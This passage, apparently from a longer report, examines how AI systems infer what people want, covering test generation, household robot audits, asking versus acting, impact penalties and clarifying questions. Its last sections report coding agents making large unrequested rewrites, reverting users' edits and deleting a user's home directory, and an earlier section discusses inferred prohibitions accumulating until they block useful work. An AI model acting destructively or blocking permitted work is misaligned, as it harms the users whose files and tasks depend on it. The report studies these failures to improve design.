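Models can also make the opposite error. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small edits to programs from a public collection and asked eight models to write tests for the edited versions. About 20% of the 119,163 tests failed, and more than 99% of those would have passed on the original program, which the models had not been shown. One program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the edit made it skip the last string. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still wrote a test that expected it to count all ten strings.

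In an audit, that test would count as revealing a fault. Haroon and colleagues counted it as a failure because they treated the edit as a new requirement that the tests should follow. Nothing in the program determines which description is right, so the auditor has to decide in advance which version people wanted, and the error rates depend on that decision.

The models probably followed the original here because programs like these are common and their usual purpose is familiar. Konstantinou and colleagues found earlier that models also take clues from names. When they replaced descriptive names in the tests with labels such as "test0" and "var0", the models' accuracy fell by as much as 15 points. A household system may likewise recognize that a scarf in a toy box is out of place, but have much more trouble with an object that only one family owns.

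### Starting from written requirements

If the code is a poor guide to its purpose, a system could start from a statement of what people want. Ma and Eisty (July 2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten real bugs from a Java library. They described the correct behaviour of each function in plain language and asked five models to write code that would produce the expected results. The models saw the description and basic details such as the function's name, but not the program.

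The best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the researchers' interpretation of the requirement on 89% of test cases and the actual program on 86%. Four of the five models matched the requirement more closely than the program. We would expect this small advantage, since the models had little else to work from. All five did poorly on a bug that involved counting digits to choose a type of number.

Ma and Eisty call their study a pilot. They also wrote the requirements after looking at how developers had fixed the bugs, so each description covered the behaviour that had gone wrong. People who write requirements before a program exists don't know which details will matter.

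A good description does not guarantee a good test. According to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites detected at most about 30% of faults even when models had both a written specification and inputs known to trigger the fault. Separating the purpose from the code removes one source of error, but the model still has to work out the correct result.

### A protocol for a household

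The same kind of audit could test a robot that learns from the state of a home. Collin and Ayub's experiment with deliberately misplaced objects was a small step in this direction, but it covered only accidents. A fuller audit would plant an example of each class of side effect that such robots are likely to mistake for a target.

| Class of side effect | What to plant | Sign that the robot thinks somebody wanted it |
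|---|---|---|
| Accident | A scarf that fell into the toy box | It puts other scarves there |
| Feature of the route | A mat on the shortest way to the fridge | It takes detours to cross mats |
| Cost of success | Nearly empty washing-up liquid beside clean dishes | It avoids refilling the bottle |
| Passing stage | Shopping that somebody has only half unpacked | It stores tins on the worktop |
| Ordinary process | Dead leaves that blew in under the door | It cleans around them |
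| Structural necessity | A wet sink after washing-up | It wets a dry sink |
| Relic | A stair gate in a home where the children have grown up | It keeps the gate shut |
| Joint result | A thermostat set between two people's preferences | It keeps that setting when one of them is away |

Before the audit, the residents write down what they want in each room, and the auditors hide the list from the robot and its designers. The auditors then set up the conditions and let ordinary activity produce as many of the features as possible. For example, they should ask somebody to wash up instead of pouring water into the sink themselves, because washing up also leaves wet dishes and a damp cloth, which the robot could use as evidence. Afterwards, the auditors ask the residents about every planted feature. If somebody has grown fond of the mat, for example, the auditors exclude it from the count.

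The most important control is a second run in the same room without the planted feature. If the robot puts scarves in the toy box in that run too, the fallen scarf didn't cause the error. The two runs differ in only one respect, like the faulty and correct versions of a program.

Another control is a change that should make no difference, such as replacing a blue mug with a red one. Haroon and colleagues made harmless edits to programs, including adding misleading comments and branches that did nothing, and the share of tests that passed fell from 100% to 79%. Some of that drop might have happened without any edit, because they had kept only programs for which the first set of tests had all passed. So the auditors should also run the robot twice in an unchanged room.

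Auditors should show people the same evidence the robot saw and ask them to guess what the family wants. If people also mistakenly conclude that the family still wants the stair gate, the room may not contain enough evidence to tell, and the auditors should report such cases separately.

The auditors must also check how the designers chose the robot's inferences. If the designers kept only inferences that reproduced the room exactly as the robot found it, they applied the same rule as a tool that keeps only passing tests. Under this rule, they would have rejected the inference that the scarf was out of place, because the robot found the scarf in the toy box. Running the audit with and without the rule would show how much of the error the rule causes.

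Two error rates are necessary:

false-target rate = planted side effects treated as wanted / all planted side effects

missed-target rate = known targets not treated as wanted / all known targets

Suppose there are 40 planted side effects and 40 targets from the residents' lists. If the robot treats 6 of the side effects as wanted and misses 10 of the targets, its false-target rate is 15% and its missed-target rate is 25%. Reporting only the false-target rate would make a robot that never inferred any goals look perfect, because that rate would be zero even though the robot missed every target. The auditors should report both rates overall and for each class, because a robot might handle accidents well and relics badly.

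They should also estimate uncertainty by counting homes rather than objects, just as Charoosaei and colleagues resampled whole pull requests. Suppose an audit of one planted feature in each of 30 homes finds no errors. The true error rate could still be nearly 10%, because at that rate 30 homes would show no errors about 5% of the time.

The auditors can leave the robot in the home for several weeks to find out how long errors last. Each time the robot returns the scarf to the toy box, it creates new evidence that scarves belong there. After a week, a resident puts the scarf on its hook, and the auditors record whether the robot leaves it there.

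A robot with low error rates in an audit can still make many mistakes in a real home. An audit may contain as many targets as side effects, but a home probably has far more side effects. At the rates above, a robot in a home with 20 targets and 200 side effects would correctly identify 15 targets and mistake 30 side effects for targets, so two-thirds of the goals it inferred would be wrong. Even this estimate assumes that ordinary side effects are as easy to recognize as planted ones. Auditors can plant only the side effects they think of, and a fallen scarf is much easier to recognize as an accident than a chair left in the wrong corner after somebody cleaned the floor.

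## What to do when the purpose stays uncertain

A robot may have to act before it knows whether somebody wanted a feature. Suppose it is tidying Alice's hall and finds a flat stone by the front door. It puts the probability that she wants the stone there at 0.1, close to the proportion of targets in the earlier home with 20 targets and 200 side effects. Throwing away something she wanted would cost 100, needlessly keeping a side effect would cost 5, and asking her would cost 1. The expected costs are

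throwing it away: 0.1 × 100 = 10

keeping it: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

asking: 1, if her answer is reliable

The robot should ask, even though the stone is probably there by accident. If it can't ask, it should keep the stone, because throwing it away has a lower expected loss than keeping it only when the probability that she wants it is below 5/105, or about 0.048. If the answers are reliable, asking has the lowest expected loss at any probability between 0.01 and 0.8. Each row of this table after the first changes one number.

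| Situation | Throw away | Keep | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | Ask |
| Probability that she wants it is 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Throw away |
| Probability that she wants it is 0.9 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Keep |
| A wrong removal costs only 4 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1 | Throw away |
| Alice is hard to reach, so asking costs 6 | 10 | 4.5 | 6 | Keep |
| Her answers are wrong 30% of the time | 10 | 4.5 | 5.35 | Keep |

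The robot itself can sometimes reduce the harm of a wrong removal. If it puts the stone in a cupboard for a month instead of in the bin, Alice can easily get it back.

The figure of 100 is also a guess, because a robot that doesn't know what the stone is for can't know its value. Suppose there is a 0.09 chance that the stone is a doorstop worth 10 and a 0.01 chance that it is a keepsake worth 910. The expected loss from throwing it away is still 10, but the keepsake accounts for 9.1 of that. A robot that considered only the doorstop would estimate the loss at 0.9 and throw the stone away.

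Alice might answer one question but not 220, so the robot should first ask about the features where an answer saves the most. Asking about the stone saves 3.5 compared with keeping it. If the probability had been 0.75, asking would have saved only 0.25.

### Combining an inferred goal with an instruction

An instruction tells the robot what Alice wants done, but usually leaves out most of what she wants kept. When Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the reward for following an instruction, they gave the instruction a weight, λ:

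final weights = inferred weights + λ × instruction weights

The two parts often conflict, because RLSP favours the status quo, whereas people mostly give instructions because they want something to change.

Suppose Alice asks the robot to move a pile of books from the floor to a shelf. RLSP has wrongly inferred that she wanted the pile there and assigned it a value of 2, while assigning the unbroken vase 0.8. The instruction gives a reward of 1 for moving the books and another 0.5 for doing it quickly, but the quick route breaks the vase. Moving the books by the slow route is worthwhile only if λ is above 2, but the quick route is better than the slow one once λ is above 1.6, so no value of λ makes the robot move the books and spare the vase. If RLSP had assigned the vase a value of 5, any λ between 2 and 10 would have worked.

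Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they compared. They could do this because they had written the true reward themselves, but nobody could tune λ that way in Alice's house, where the true reward is unknown.

They also tried putting the instruction into the prior, so that RLSP starts by assuming that Alice's own goals resemble it. This looks more principled than the simple sum, but the assumption is wrong in a predictable way, because Alice is asking for a change to a state that her own behaviour produced. In the three settings where they compared the methods, both did about equally well, and the simple sum was perhaps slightly more robust.

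Their more promising proposal, which they didn't test, is to separate the task Alice was doing (going to the black door) from the conditions she kept while doing it (not breaking vases). The robot would add only the conditions to its new instruction. If it recognized the pile of books as left over from a task, any λ below 1.6 would work.

To find the conditions, a designer could model Alice as pursuing several goals in turn, or the house as the work of several people with different goals. The conditions would stay the same as the tasks varied, but so would any side effect that accompanies everything Alice does. If the hall carpet lies on the way to every room, for example, crossing it would look like a condition.

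### Prohibitions and tasks

Shah and colleagues also doubted whether a robot should perform inferred tasks at all, since it might do one of them instead of the task Alice had set. Inferred prohibitions are generally safer. If the robot wrongly concludes that nobody may touch the stone, it leaves the stone where Alice is already used to having it. If it wrongly concludes that she collects stones, it may fill the hall with them. A robot can also usually obey many prohibitions at once, but it has limited time for tasks. And RLSP still inferred prohibitions correctly when the length of time Alice had been acting was overestimated, although it got some tasks wrong.

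This advantage disappears when a state needs upkeep. A rule against letting the houseplants die requires the robot to act, because they will die if it does nothing. Circumstances can also change. If Alice has always kept the cellar door shut, a robot that refuses to open it does little harm until somebody collapses on the other side and needs help.

Prohibitions can also accumulate until they block useful work. If a robot has 50 mistaken prohibitions, each with an independent 2% chance of blocking a given instruction, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it.

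### Penalties on all change

A designer could avoid guessing what people want by penalizing change itself. Relative reachability, which Shah and colleagues compared with RLSP, does this by counting the states that the robot's actions have put out of reach. Suppose a room has ten squares where the robot can stand and a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes 20 possible states. The robot can reach all of them while the vase is whole, but only ten once it is broken, so breaking it incurs half the maximum penalty. Attainable utility preservation, which the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed in 2018, instead penalizes changes in how well the robot could pursue a range of other goals.

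Neither method relies on information about human preferences, so neither can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one. If Alice asks for a cake, cracking an egg halves the number of reachable states just as breaking the vase does. An observer could distinguish the two by inferring her preferences, for example from the cake tins and the eggshells in the bin.

A smaller penalty would permit the cake but would protect the vase less. Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in the room with the battery-powered train. When the instruction explicitly rewarded keeping the train running, robots with either relative reachability or a penalty for changed features succeeded only if the penalty was small.

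Yet both of those penalties work even where Alice's behaviour has left no evidence. They protected the vase far from her usual route, while RLSP let the robot break it. A sensible design might therefore start with a mild penalty on all irreversible change, then raise or lower it for particular features as evidence comes in. Shah and colleagues did not test such a combination.

### Chesterton's fence

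The best-known argument for leaving unexplained features alone comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would not let the reformer remove it until he finds out what it was for.

Chesterton's argument is strong for fences because somebody has to build them, and a reformer's ignorance of the reason is weak evidence that the builder had none. It is much less persuasive for a scarf in a toy box, which could have fallen there. Chesterton wanted reformers to learn the reason as well as be cautious, because they can then check whether it still applies, as it no longer does for a stair gate once the children have grown up.

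The drawback of preserving everything is that material accumulates. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, measured this accumulation in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Across 1,867 projects and 247,694 instructions, the number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. People deleted new instructions more readily than old ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the main problem were instructions going out of date. They also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Both findings suggest that people become reluctant to delete an instruction once they don't know why it is there. Old instructions might survive because they are more useful, but a statistical model of that explanation fitted the data poorly.

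About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost when somebody deleted at least three-quarters of a file at once. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through such a purge, instructions then accumulated again faster than before. So keeping every unexplained instruction can lead somebody to delete nearly all of them at once, including some that were still needed.

When the reason for an instruction has been lost, testing is a poor substitute for knowing it. Two instructions may cover the same requirement, so removing either one does no harm but removing both does. To be certain, a developer would have to test every combination of instructions, and the 39 in the median file have about 550 billion combinations.

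Chakrabarti's solution is to write the reason beside each instruction. In one experiment, AI models maintained lists of instructions for 51 rounds while trying to meet hidden requirements. Lists without reasons ended up 211% longer than the original instructions used to build the test, while lists with reasons ended up 1.4% longer. Both kinds of list met 44% of the requirements, compared with about 86% for the original instructions, so the reasons kept the lists short but didn't help the models discover most of the requirements. The reasons also had to be relevant to the task, since in a shorter experiment, models that read comments from unrelated tasks kept their lists short but met about 5 percentage points fewer requirements.

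A smaller test on real projects used 680 task-instruction pairs. An AI model that had reconstructed reasons from the project history deleted 17% of each file, and agents using the shortened files followed 44% of the instructions. Without reasons, the model deleted only 6%, and agents followed 38%. Chakrabarti still recommends that a person stay involved in deletions and that automatic pruning leave safety instructions alone.

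A household robot could also record the reasons behind its instructions. If Alice explains that the stone holds the door open on windy days, the robot should record that along with the order to keep the stone. When she buys a doorstop, it will have a reason to ask again whether she wants to keep the stone.

### Abstaining

The system that Collin and Ayub published in June 2026 treats "unplaced" as one of the places an object can go. A small model learns from a household's past arrangements and gives each place a probability. The system then calculates the margin between the two highest probabilities. If the top shelf has 0.41 and the drawer 0.38, the margin is 0.03. In the tests with invented households, the system passed the decision to a large language model when the margin was below 0.05.

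| System | Objects correctly left unplaced | Objects correctly placed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 56% | 17% | 38% |
| Language model alone | 22% | 30% | 25% |
| Both combined | 47% | 25% | 39% |

The language model was better at finding the right place for an object but much worse at leaving one alone. Combining the two made the system more balanced but barely improved overall accuracy. Collin and Ayub had randomly discarded 60% of the objects that should stay unplaced, so the overall figures partly reflect that choice.

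The system never consults the user. When the small model is uncertain, the system uses another model that is given only the same arrangements. Collin and Ayub also tested APRICOT, which can ask users about their preferences, but they turned its questions off, so the comparison doesn't show how much asking would have helped.

The margin also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. For Alice's stone, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.8. A robot using this rule would throw the stone away without asking, with an expected loss of 10, when asking would have meant a loss of 1.

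### Asking

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, an assistant that infers goals through conversation and doesn't need a fixed list of them. Someone planning a cake might ask for ingredients, then mention that it is for 12 people, and later that it can't contain dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones.

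In one version of GOOD, the language model compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely. Each win adds two to a set's win total, and each loss adds two to its loss total. A set that wins three comparisons and loses one has a score of 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The assistant acts on sets with high, stable scores and can discuss the others with the user. More comparisons make a score look more certain, but they can't correct an error the model makes consistently, because the same model judges the same conversation each time.

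Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included rewordings of the right answer, pairwise comparison chose one of them every time, while simpler prompts succeeded 56 to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods, so good ranking is of little use unless the right goal is among the candidates.

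In tests on shopping, housework and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring, though small checks with human judges gave similar rankings.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when left to decide for themselves when to ask. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates several versions of a program and asks about differences in their behavior, but many of its questions are unnecessary. CONTRA filters out such questions. With a limit of five questions, it had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones in all four agents tested.

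Even a necessary question is wasted if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 coding tasks with missing information, therefore considers both how much a piece of information would help and whether users can supply it. If Alice has no idea where the stone came from or whether she wants it, the robot loses 1 by asking and still has to keep the stone, for a total loss of 5.5.

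### How coding agents treat unexplained work

An agent can also act first and report its doubts afterwards. This makes sense when the change is easy to undo, as it usually is in code with a saved history. When Xu and Wu told agents to give existing code precedence and report any conflict with the documentation, the agents reported the conflict in all 160 runs. Without that instruction, Codex CLI mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs. When Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated documentation, it typically removed about 200 lines from nine files, a large change for a user to discover without warning.

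Noticing a conflict doesn't ensure that an agent handles it well. In 45 runs by Zhu and colleagues, an agent saw code that used a different format for another kind of data. It discussed the difference in 22 runs but still copied the nearest examples every time. Written rules worked in real software as well as in the small web service. In four open-source projects, adding a written rule raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

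An agent may also find edits that a user made while it was working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when this happened. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI also instructed the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

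It is easier for an agent to leave a user's work alone than to do that and also finish the task. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for not overwriting users' changes, but only 0.44 for also completing the task correctly. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.44. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss.

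Some losses have nothing to do with misjudging a purpose. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases while running with full access to their computers. It tried to change the setting for a temporary folder and accidentally erased the whole home directory. Asking what the files were for would not have prevented this, but a backup would have made the mistake much less damaging.
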